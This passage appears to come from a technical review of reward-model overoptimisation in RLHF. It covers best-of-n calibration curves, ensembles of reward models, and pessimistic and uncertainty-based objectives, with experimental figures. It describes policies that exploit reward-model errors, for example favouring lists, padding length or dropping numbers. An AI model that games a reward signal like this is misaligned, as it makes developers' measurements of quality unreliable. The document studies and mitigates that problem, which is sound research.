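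One possible explanation is that the accuracy test used answers from other language models. Wen and colleagues tested accuracy on answers from the model they were optimising, but this did not consistently improve the predictions. The quality of the answers in the test mattered more. The most informative pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder, so it depends more on whether the reward model can recognise the best answers.

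Independent noise of a single size would not produce this pattern, because accuracy in any part of the quality range would indicate how noisy the reward model was. Errors also seem to depend on the subject. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with success on maths prompts, while accuracy on chat, coding or safety pairs correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. Under PPO, however, accuracy on maths pairs barely predicted success on maths prompts.

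### True reward by score rank

Gui and colleagues replace the single accuracy figure with a curve. They rank the answers to each prompt by proxy reward, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and calculate the average true reward Q(u) at each rank. They call this the calibration curve. Since the rank of the winner among n draws has density n·u^(n−1), the average true reward of best-of-n is

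V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1.

This formula needs no assumption about noise, and stretching the scores without reordering them doesn't change its result. At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so the rest of the curve has little influence.

Gui and colleagues also work out the effect of one more draw:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u).

The new draw changes the result only if it beats all the earlier ones. The factor u^n is the probability that the first n draws all rank below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one ranks above it. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so at n = 99 the effect of the extra draw depends mainly on whether the curve is rising or falling around the 99th percentile. More draws can therefore make the answers worse only if the curve falls somewhere.

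Suppose half of the answers in the bottom 90% of scores are correct, along with 80% of those between the 90th and 99th percentiles, but only 20% of the top 1%. A randomly drawn answer is correct 52% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers raises accuracy to a peak of 66% at n = 17, but accuracy falls to 42% at n = 100 and 20% at n = 1,000. Only about 2% of random pairs include an answer from the top 1%, so the problem would have little effect on measured pairwise accuracy.

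### Six failures among 65 tests

Gui and colleagues tested whether real calibration curves turn downward, using a public collection of answers with known correctness. The collection covered five tasks: competition maths, graduate-level science, general exam questions, short Python programs and following precise instructions. Four language models had written 32 answers to each prompt, and 13 reward models had scored them, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

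Because 32 answers per prompt are too few to measure the top 1%, Gui and colleagues compared the four highest-scoring answers with all 32. The difference in the share of correct answers, which they call the tail excess, was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all on Python programs. In the table, rank accuracy is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, and chance would give 50%.

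| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (percentage points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Eurus was the only reward model with a statistically clear rise and fall. It did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 points by n = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). The last four never improved on a random draw, though the result for the smaller InternLM2 model is uncertain.

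Noise that is independent of correctness can't make selected answers worse on average than random ones, however heavy its tails, so the errors in the clear cases must depend on correctness. Kwa and colleagues also examined Starling, and its scores for Llama-written text looked roughly normal to them. A reward model can therefore have roughly normal scores on one kind of text and still score wrong answers above correct ones on another.

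Gui and colleagues then tested which measurements could predict harm. They split the prompts into two halves, chose the best n on each half, and compared it with n = 32 on the other half. The chosen n did reliably better in nine of the 130 tests. The tail excess ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 98.3% of the time, and low rank accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference well within the uncertainty.

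Rank accuracy did so well because these failures were not limited to the top of the curve. All six reward models were close to chance or below it at telling correct programs from wrong ones. None of them resembled the invented example above, with good ranking overall and a bad top 1%, though such a model is mathematically possible. The spread of the highest scores, which uses no information about correctness, did worse than guessing, at 35.5%.

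### Which answers get overrated

A reward model can work on one language model's answers and fail on another's. The four Python programs that the reward model Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models in the table also selected better-than-average programs in some cases and worse-than-average ones in others, depending on which model wrote them. A single number therefore can't describe a reward model's error for every policy.

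Wrong programs with high scores tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had valid syntax, a description of the function, and explanatory text outside the code. They were less likely to include examples or checks of the output. This fits causal Goodhart, with reward models treating signs of careful work as evidence of correctness. But Gui and colleagues did not edit these features and rescore the programs, so they can't say whether polish caused the high scores.

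A separate experiment suggests that an unfamiliar format can also cause failures. Qwen2.5 7B generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school-level maths problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received the question and answer in their usual format, none of the eight curves showed a clear decline by n = 256. The researchers then gave the reward models only the answers, formatted as if a user had written them. On the competition problems, the Tulu 3 reward model did best at n = 4 and lost 6.0 points by n = 256.

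The clear decline disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question but the usual format remained, so the missing question does not seem to be the main cause. The change of format probably contributed. That would make this a case of extremal Goodhart, although the decline came from changing the reward model's input rather than from optimising a policy.

Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers often have more variable scores than correct ones. They used much larger samples, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering maths, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored the answers with six reward models that ranked near the top of a recent benchmark. Correct answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, but some best-of-n curves still rose and then fell, especially with a reward model called RAMO.

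Scores vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones, which is evidence that the error depends on correctness, since independent error would give both groups the same spread. Some of the spread among wrong answers may reflect real differences in quality, because one wrong answer can be nearly right and another nonsense. Those differences matter for judging the reward model, but if only correct answers count, best-of-n still fails when it selects a nearly right answer.

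A reward model can be accurate overall but much less accurate on one kind of failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model for robots ranked successes above failures 85% of the time overall, but above attempts on the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. Training against this model made wrong-drawer attempts more common.

### Beyond the sample sizes tested

The failures on Python programs appeared by n = 32, so larger samples are not needed to establish them. The absence of failures elsewhere is weaker evidence, because a sample can miss rare errors. If one answer in a million had an enormous error, a sample of 16,000 answers, like the one Kwa and colleagues drew from Llama, would include no such answers 98% of the time.

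The calibration curve has the same limitation. Under Gui and colleagues' bound on the effect of rare errors, a flaw in only the top 0.01% of scores can change the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most 0.3 percentage points. At n = 60,000, about the largest value Gao and colleagues tested, more than 99% of winners would come from that top 0.01%. Testing more prompts makes the curve more precise at each rank but doesn't add the ranks that only a pool larger than 32 answers would contain. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

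Even the 10,000-answer samples correspond to only about 8 nats of optimisation by best-of-n, and reinforcement learning can go further. Apart from the PPO runs of Wen and colleagues, all the language-model measurements above used fixed sets of text, so they can't show how reward models score the answers a policy learns to write during training.

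## Whether averaging several reward models removes the error

A more direct way to study these errors is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, optimise a policy against their combined score, and see which mistakes the policy still exploits. Averaging the scores usually reduces an error that only one model makes, such as overrating answers that open with a joke, but not an error that all the models share, such as overrating long answers. Averaging is therefore both a possible remedy and a test of how much harm comes from errors that differ between reward models.

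### Shared and individual error

Suppose that reward model i gives an answer the score

U_i = V + c + d_i,

where c is an error that all the models share and d_i is an error of model i alone. Across answers, c has variance s² and each d_i has variance t², and all these quantities are independent of one another and of V. Averaging m models leaves V and c unchanged, but the individual errors partly cancel, so the error variance of the mean is

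s² + t²/m.

The table uses Var(V) = 1 and s² = t² = 0.5, so a single model has the same error variance as in the earlier examples. The last column assumes normal distributions.

| Number of models | Error variance | Correlation with true reward | Average true reward of best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 2.01 |
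| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.82 | 2.05 |

Averaging five models gives about three quarters of the improvement that averaging an unlimited number would. Even an unlimited number would reach only 2.05, compared with 2.51 for a perfect reward model, because averaging doesn't remove the error the models share. If all the error were individual, the average of five models would have a correlation of 0.91 with the true reward.

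How much error the reward models share depends on how they differ. Models built on the same pretrained language model would probably all inherit an impure feature, such as the earlier one that mixed clarity with a habit of wording. If they were pretrained separately, each might mix clarity with a different habit, and averaging would then reduce the error.

Averaging can't remove an error that every model shares, whether that error is systematic or pure noise, such as the wording habit.

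### Mean, median and minimum

The rule for combining scores matters more if the individual errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the models share no error and, for large x, each model's error independently exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

The mean of five errors exceeds x when their sum exceeds 5x. With heavy tails, one model's error nearly always makes up most of a sum that large, so the probability is about 5 · 1/(5x)³, or 1/(25x³). Averaging makes large errors 25 times rarer but leaves the exponent at 3. The median exceeds x only if at least three of the five errors do. There are ten ways to choose three models, so the probability is about 10/x⁹. The minimum exceeds x only if all five errors do, which has probability 1/x¹⁵.

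| Combined score | Chance of an error above 10 | Error that one answer in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Mean of five | 1 in 25,000 | 34 |
| Median of five | 1 in 100 million | 6 |
| Minimum of five | 1 in a million billion | 2.5 |

If V is normal, none of these rules prevents catastrophic Goodhart in theory, because even a power law with an exponent of 15 is heavy-tailed. With the median or minimum, however, it occurs only under far more optimisation than developers use in practice. None of the rules reduces the shared error c, because c raises all five scores, and therefore their mean, median and minimum, by the same amount.

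When the individual errors are normal, the mean works better than the median or minimum. It reduces the variance of these errors to 20% of t², compared with 29% for the median and 45% for the minimum. With s² = t² = 0.5, the correlation with true reward is 0.79 for the mean, 0.78 for the median and 0.76 for the minimum. If huge individual errors are causing the harm, the median or minimum should do clearly better than the mean, so comparing the three gives a rough test for heavy tails.

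The median and minimum also require scores with a common zero point, which comparisons don't supply. If one model scored every answer to a prompt five points higher than the others did, the ranking by mean score would stay the same, but the minimum would in effect ignore that model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

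### Separate pretraining and separate fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models share the same errors. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned every language model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task at each size.

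The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries consistent with the article. The first two used human comparisons. For the third, the reward models learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on familiar data. The largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed more under optimisation. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 points over a single draw. Reward models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning scored the chosen summaries only 1.96 points higher than a single draw, and those with different pretraining scored them 1.68 points higher. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that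 did the choosing. Comparing only models that differed in fine-tuning would have revealed less than half of this model-specific gain.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models, either with the same pretraining (a fine-tuning ensemble) or with different pretraining (a pretraining ensemble). The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same comparisons, scored the selected answer higher than one from the starting policy. The ensemble results in the table use the mean of the five models' scores.

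| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, best-of-64, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit, best-of-64, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit, best-of-64, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Pretraining each reward model separately helped in every comparison. On Reddit summaries, five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each together did about as well as a single model with 3 billion parameters.

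The mean was usually the best combining rule or close to it. For the largest pretraining ensemble on Reddit summaries, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. These results show no sign of harm from heavy-tailed errors in individual reward models, although 64 draws are too few to encounter very rare errors. The median also had no consistent advantage under reinforcement learning, which optimises harder.

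Ensembles made a much larger difference under reinforcement learning. The next table gives the judge's average score for dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models, with each ensemble again using the mean of its members' rewards.

| KL penalty β | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
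| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model hardly mattered. With the weakest penalty, the policy trained with a single reward model collapsed, while the policy trained with the pretraining ensemble lost only part of its gains. Much of the collapse must therefore have come from errors that differ between training runs. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the pretraining ensemble's score was still rising at the weakest penalty tested.

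This result doesn't show that noise caused the collapse. Chance in training also affects how a reward model extrapolates to unusual answers, so an individual model's error can be extremal Goodhart. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence for this on Reddit summaries, where the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's answers as reinforcement learning progressed, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Independent noise of a fixed size, by contrast, doesn't grow as the policy moves away from its starting point.

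The figures in both tables are probably too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and may make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, as a judge. It also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues were more negative about ensembles than Coste and colleagues, who had used synthetic labels.

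### Mistakes that every model made

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that policies acquired even when they trained against a pretraining ensemble.

In the dialogue task, about half of the policy's answers ended up as lists. Only about 8% of the training answers were lists, and the share was similar among preferred and rejected answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which probably made them less likely to contradict the article because they made fewer specific claims. Ensembles helped little on the news task, and pretraining the reward models separately made hardly any difference.

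The longer Reddit summaries fit causal Goodhart. People slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, and optimisation exaggerated that preference far beyond the lengths in that data. The lists are harder to explain that way, because the training data showed no clear preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training answers. They suggest that ensembles underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong way, which would be extremal Goodhart.

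These failures are good evidence that systematic error causes much of the damage. They appeared with five separately pretrained models, so they were not caused by a quirk of one training run. But the models shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a set of preference data, and models that differed in these ways might have shared fewer mistakes.

### What a very large ensemble converges to

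*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses ensembles whose members are independent draws from a distribution of reward models, such as repeated runs of one training procedure. Let Ū be the average score that infinitely many draws would give an answer. The paper proves that, if all rewards are bounded, the expected true reward of the policy optimised against the mean of m models converges, as m grows, to that of the policy optimised against Ū. The expected gap is at most proportional to 1/√m, so halving this bound takes four times as many models.

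If the members are unbiased for every answer, then Ū = V and the ensemble's policy approaches the one a perfect reward model would produce. If they share a bias c, then Ū = V + c and the policy approaches the one that is optimal for the biased score. A very large ensemble would remove any independent noise in the earlier sycophancy example, but at β = 0.1 the share of agreeing answers would still rise from 20% to 97%.

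The proof first bounds how much the true reward can differ between policies optimised against two different reward functions. The difference is at most

C · SD(V) · D,

where SD(V) is the standard deviation of the true reward and D is the root-mean-square difference between the two reward functions, both over the starting policy's answers. For the mean of m models and Ū, D is typically t/√m, which gives the rate.

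The constant C can be very large. If B is the largest absolute reward, the theorem only bounds C by exp(2B/β)/β, which is about 330,000 for B = 3 and β = 0.5. When the penalty is weak, the policy can concentrate on answers that were rare at the start, where two reward functions can differ greatly even if they are close on average. The theorem therefore gives the direction and rate of convergence, but not a practical estimate of how many models a developer needs.

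### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that developers cannot detect errors shared by all the reward models from the scores without outside information or further assumptions. If five reward models all give an answer a score of 3, its true reward may be 3, or it may be 0 with a shared error of 3.

The variance of the models' scores for the same answer, which measures their disagreement, is t²(m − 1)/m on average. It doesn't depend on s², so models can agree closely while sharing a large error. They can also disagree widely when their average is accurate. Finding the shared error requires another source of evidence, such as human judgement or problems with checkable answers.

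Afrin and Shihab estimated that four learned judges were together worth only about 1.5 judges with independent errors. In the model above, the equivalent number of independent judges is

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ = s²/(s² + t²)

is the correlation between two judges' errors. A value of 1.5 for four judges implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited panel would be worth only 1.8 independent judges. The estimate is rough, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge. That judge's own random mistakes look like shared error, while any mistakes it has in common with the panel disappear from the estimate.

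One test used school-level maths problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score from five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the single judge that had done best on separate data. Ranking answers by their lowest score from the five judges gave 10.8%, but no combining rule was reliably better or worse than the mean.

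Across all the judges, the five-judge mean selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the selected answers, and the evidence for this effect was stronger. The test was unusually hard because only about 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the size of these effects may not carry over to stronger models.

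### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score an answer as a single model. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed reducing this computation by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their weights to make one model. This would give exactly the average of their scores if the models had identical internal features and differed only in the final weighted sum, but in a full network it only approximates that average.

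*WARM* relies on the observation that the weights of models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay "linearly mode connected", meaning that points on the straight line between two sets of weights also give accurate models. Separately pretrained networks generally lack this property, so weight averaging suits fine-tuning ensembles and gives up the separate pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Montti reported in the trade publication *Search Engine Journal* that the WARM researchers acknowledge their method doesn't remove every bias in the preference data.

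Google has reported using weight averaging for released models. *Gemma* (2024) describes a single reward function, trained on human comparisons, for the first generation of open Gemma models. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with an improved version of WARM, using weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. Gemma 3's training also used rewards from running code and checking maths answers, which don't depend on a learned reward model. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes a similar approach to post-training but doesn't mention weight averaging in its account of instruction tuning, so it is unclear whether Google kept the method.

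Other low-compute ensembles share most of one network. Their members may differ only in their final layers, or each may have its own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a common model. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles of adapters resisted overoptimisation better than ensembles of final layers. This fits the division into shared and individual error, since adapters let more of the network vary between members.

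Fu and Xue's method copies some of a model's layers into eight "experts", trains them on preference data, and merges them into a network of the original size. One expert is always active and gets 75% of the weight in the merger. In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged reward model scored answers as fast as an ordinary one, while an ensemble of four took four times as long.

The resulting policies were about equally good. When GPT-4.1 nano compared them, the policy trained with the best merged model won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained with the four-model mean, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. A policy trained with another version of the merged model won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The reward models in this experiment were weak. On a test of helpfulness, the ordinary one was only 44.6% accurate and the best merged one 57.6%. Reinforcement learning with the merged models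 reached higher gold scores than with the ordinary one, but those scores still fell after their peak.

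## Whether pessimistic objectives do better than averaging

Averaging five reward models reduces an error made by only one of them to a fifth of its size, but the policy can still exploit the error if it is large enough. Pessimistic objectives lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it, so optimisation gains less from answers that only some models score highly.

### Two pessimistic rules

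Coste and colleagues tested two such rules on language models. Worst-case optimisation gives each answer the lowest score from any of the m reward models:

U_worst = min(U₁, …, U_m).

Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean score Ū and subtracts a multiple of the variance:

U_weighted = Ū − λ · (1/m) · Σ(U_i − Ū)².

The constant λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. In the invented example below, five reward models score a clear answer and a vague one. The vague answer contains a phrase that the fifth model greatly overrates.

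| | Clear answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Five scores | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 6.9 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | −0.57 |

The mean picks the vague answer, and both pessimistic rules pick the clear one. (So would the median, by 2.0 to 1.1.)

### When disagreement is informative

Shrinkage pulls a noisy score towards the average from either side, whereas a pessimistic penalty on disagreement between models only lowers it. If the shrunken mean were already the best estimate of the true reward V, there would be no reason to subtract a penalty as well, because a policy's expected true reward depends only on the expected value of each answer. Pessimism makes sense if the mean tends to be too high for answers that the models disagree about.

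That isn't true of every kind of error. In the earlier model, each score is the sum of V, a shared error and an individual error. If the individual errors are normal and have the same variance for every answer, the mean of the five scores is statistically independent of their variance. Disagreement is then unrelated to the error in the mean, so subtracting it only adds noise. The harm is small: with the variances used earlier (0.5 for each kind of error) and λ = 0.5, the penalty raises the error variance of a five-model ensemble from 0.60 to 0.62. Disagreement is useful only if the individual errors break one of these assumptions, for instance by being heavy-tailed or larger for unusual answers.

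Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean and both pessimistic rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the models with the lowest scores, but who pays β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting score is

−β · log( (1/m) · Σ exp(−U_i/β) ).

The formula approaches the mean as β grows, because the adversary can move less, and approaches the minimum as β goes to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β).

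In the example above, β = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5. The exact formula scores the clear answer 1.99 and the vague one 1.24, but the variance penalty gave the vague one −0.57, which is lower than any of its five scores. Hahami and colleagues note that no weighting of the models could produce such a value. They also note that a variance estimated from five models has a relative error of about 71%, so the penalty is rough even when scores are normally distributed.

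Hahami and colleagues suggest taking β from the KL penalty by default, which would remove the need to tune λ. This can give extreme values of λ. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 in their best runs, for which the formula gives λ = 50, a hundred times the value they chose. Hahami and colleagues accept that β and the KL penalty need not be equal. Their paper also has a Bayesian derivation in which uncertainty raises an answer's score instead of lowering it, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine whether to be pessimistic.

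### Five reward models and 25% wrong labels

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test in 2023, using a synthetic design like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold model, a reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the data. They trained five proxy reward models from the same pretrained language model on the same labels, varying only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main experiments each had 44 million.

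Coste and colleagues first optimised with best-of-n, using n up to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With clean labels, they found it hard to produce overoptimisation in this range. With 25% of the labels wrong, single reward models did overoptimise on average. This suggests that random labelling mistakes make overoptimisation noticeably worse, whereas Gao and colleagues' experiment had left open how much inconsistent labels matter. It was also hard to predict which reward models would fail, since the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

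With the noisy labels, the gold score also eventually fell when best-of-n sampling used the mean of the five reward models, but not when it used either pessimistic rule. All three kinds of ensemble ended with gold scores up to about 75% higher than the average single model's.

However, the mean's decline left it only slightly behind the minimum and the variance penalty. At n = 12,500, the gold model rated answers chosen by the mean above those chosen by a single model in 57.8% of comparisons. The figure was 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty, and these differences are smaller than the variation between the single models.

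Pessimism made a larger difference with PPO, as the win rates for two other sizes of reward model show. All the reward models were trained on the noisy labels, and the variance penalty used λ = 0.5.

| Reward model size | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
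| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to stop it, which removed much of the improvement. The mean did best at β = 0.1.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained against the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. This is useful evidence about the errors themselves. If the individual errors were normal with a fixed variance, seeking a high mean would not increase disagreement at all. The growth suggests that the errors have heavier tails or that they get larger as the policy moves towards unusual answers. (Some of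 it could also come from models that stretch the scale of rewards differently, which would make them disagree more about very good answers.)

### Errors that all the models share

Like the minimum, the variance penalty doesn't protect against an error that every model makes, because such an error doesn't change how much the models disagree. Suppose a third answer is padded, with a true reward of 0.5, and all five models score it between 2.4 and 2.6 because they overrate length. It beats the clear answer under the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Pessimism may even push a policy towards shared errors, because it removes the reward for answers the models disagree on but not for answers they all overrate.

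Coste and colleagues' synthetic design helps to explain why they succeeded while some habits, such as writing answers as lists, survived in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. In the synthetic design, any mistake that the proxies learn from the gold model counts as true reward. Errors that the proxies share with each other but not with the gold model still show up, and these may be why PPO needed a KL penalty as well. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, found that taking the minimum worked less well overall. Conservative rules did slightly better than the mean only for smaller reward models on Reddit summaries.

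More recent results are no more favourable to pessimism as a way of combining scores. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school-level maths problems, penalising disagreement did exactly as well as taking the minimum score, and neither was reliably better than taking the mean. The test showed no sign of a large advantage for pessimism, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested ensembles of five reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, which is much larger than Coste and colleagues' proxy reward models. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the mean was 84.8% accurate, the variance penalty 84.0%, a single model 82.9% and the minimum 82.4%. These results show that taking the minimum can discard useful information. They come from fixed pairs, however, so they don't show what happens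 under optimisation, where pessimism is supposed to help.

Sun and colleagues also found that the ensemble's five models disagreed about as much on unfamiliar material (mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text) as on ordinary chat. Since the models started from the same language model, they may have extrapolated in the same way. A pessimistic rule can't penalise a policy for moving towards unfamiliar material if disagreement doesn't increase there.

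### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Running five reward models during training takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to get an uncertainty estimate from a single model. Sun and colleagues gave their reward model two outputs for each answer, a mean score μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted chance that people prefer answer a to answer b is the average of σ(z), where σ is the Bradley–Terry function and z is normal with mean μ_a − μ_b and variance s_a² + s_b². Training on ordinary comparisons adjusts both outputs. The model tends to learn a small s where its predictions are right and a larger s where they are wrong.

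The penalty they subtract is λ times the average overlap between an answer's score distribution and those of other recent answers, measured from 0 to 1, rather than s itself. This overlap did rise on the unfamiliar material. It also rose as they reversed up to half of the training labels, then fell as they reversed more and the reversed preference became the consistent one. Ensemble disagreement showed neither pattern.

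In reinforcement learning, the policy trained against an ordinary reward model reached its best win rate around step 600 and then got worse. With the overlap penalty, the policy improved for longer and reached a higher peak than with any of the alternatives, including the ensembles. This is one of the better results for pessimism with a reward model of realistic size, though the penalty only delayed the decline.

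It isn't obvious that overlap is the right measure, because it also depends on how unusual the score is. The overlap between two answers with s = 1 falls from 1 to 0.14 as the difference between their means grows from zero to four points. A badly overrated answer with an exceptionally high score therefore counts as fairly certain unless its own s is large.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead uses the reward model's last-layer features to measure how similar an answer is to the training data, and penalises dissimilar answers. This addresses extremal Goodhart directly, because the reward model has to extrapolate on those answers. It would do less about a misleading feature that is common in the training data. In the earlier example, if "Put simply" appeared thousands of times in the training data, the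 method would not penalise answers for containing it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates a calibrated range for each score and uses it to adjust how much weight GRPO gives each reward. It reports less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three preference datasets. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the reward model itself to be pessimistic instead of adding a separate penalty. They trained a policy against this model to summarise Reddit posts, with no KL penalty, and it still wrote good summaries after moving far from its starting point. This would be the strongest case for pessimism if it carried over to other tasks, but summarisation is a narrow test.

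The quality of uncertainty estimates may depend less on the method than on the underlying model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles with single-model methods and found that model size and initialisation mattered most. Most earlier work started from general pretrained models, and the comparison suggests that much of it would have done better with models already tuned for scoring answers. *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't show which method produces the best policies.

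### Pessimism when choosing among samples

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) developed a pessimistic alternative to best-of-n that needs only one reward model and no uncertainty estimate for individual answers. They start from a worst-case bound on the proxy reward's error under best-of-n. Let e be the proxy's root-mean-square error over the starting policy's answers. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as probable as it was under that policy, so the proxy's mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most n·e², and its average error is at most √n·e. This bound grows with n because a reward model can be accurate on average and still be very wrong about a few rare answers.

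Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that the true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of a better comparison policy by at most

R·C/n + √n·e,

where R is the largest possible reward and C measures how rare the comparison policy's answers are under the starting policy. More draws make it likelier that a good answer is in the sample, which shrinks the first term, but they also give large errors more chances to win. At the best n, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to e^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n really does this badly. Their own method achieves a shortfall proportional to √C·e, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If e becomes ten times smaller, the guarantee for best-of-n improves by a factor of 4.6 and the guarantee for the pessimistic method by a factor of 10.

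The method, inference-time pessimism, gives each answer the weight

max(0, (U − τ)/β)

and picks answers with probability proportional to the starting policy's probability times this weight. The threshold τ is set so that the weights average 1, and a smaller β makes the choice greedier. (These weights are the exact solution for a chi-squared penalty, which grows faster than KL divergence when a few answers become much more probable.)

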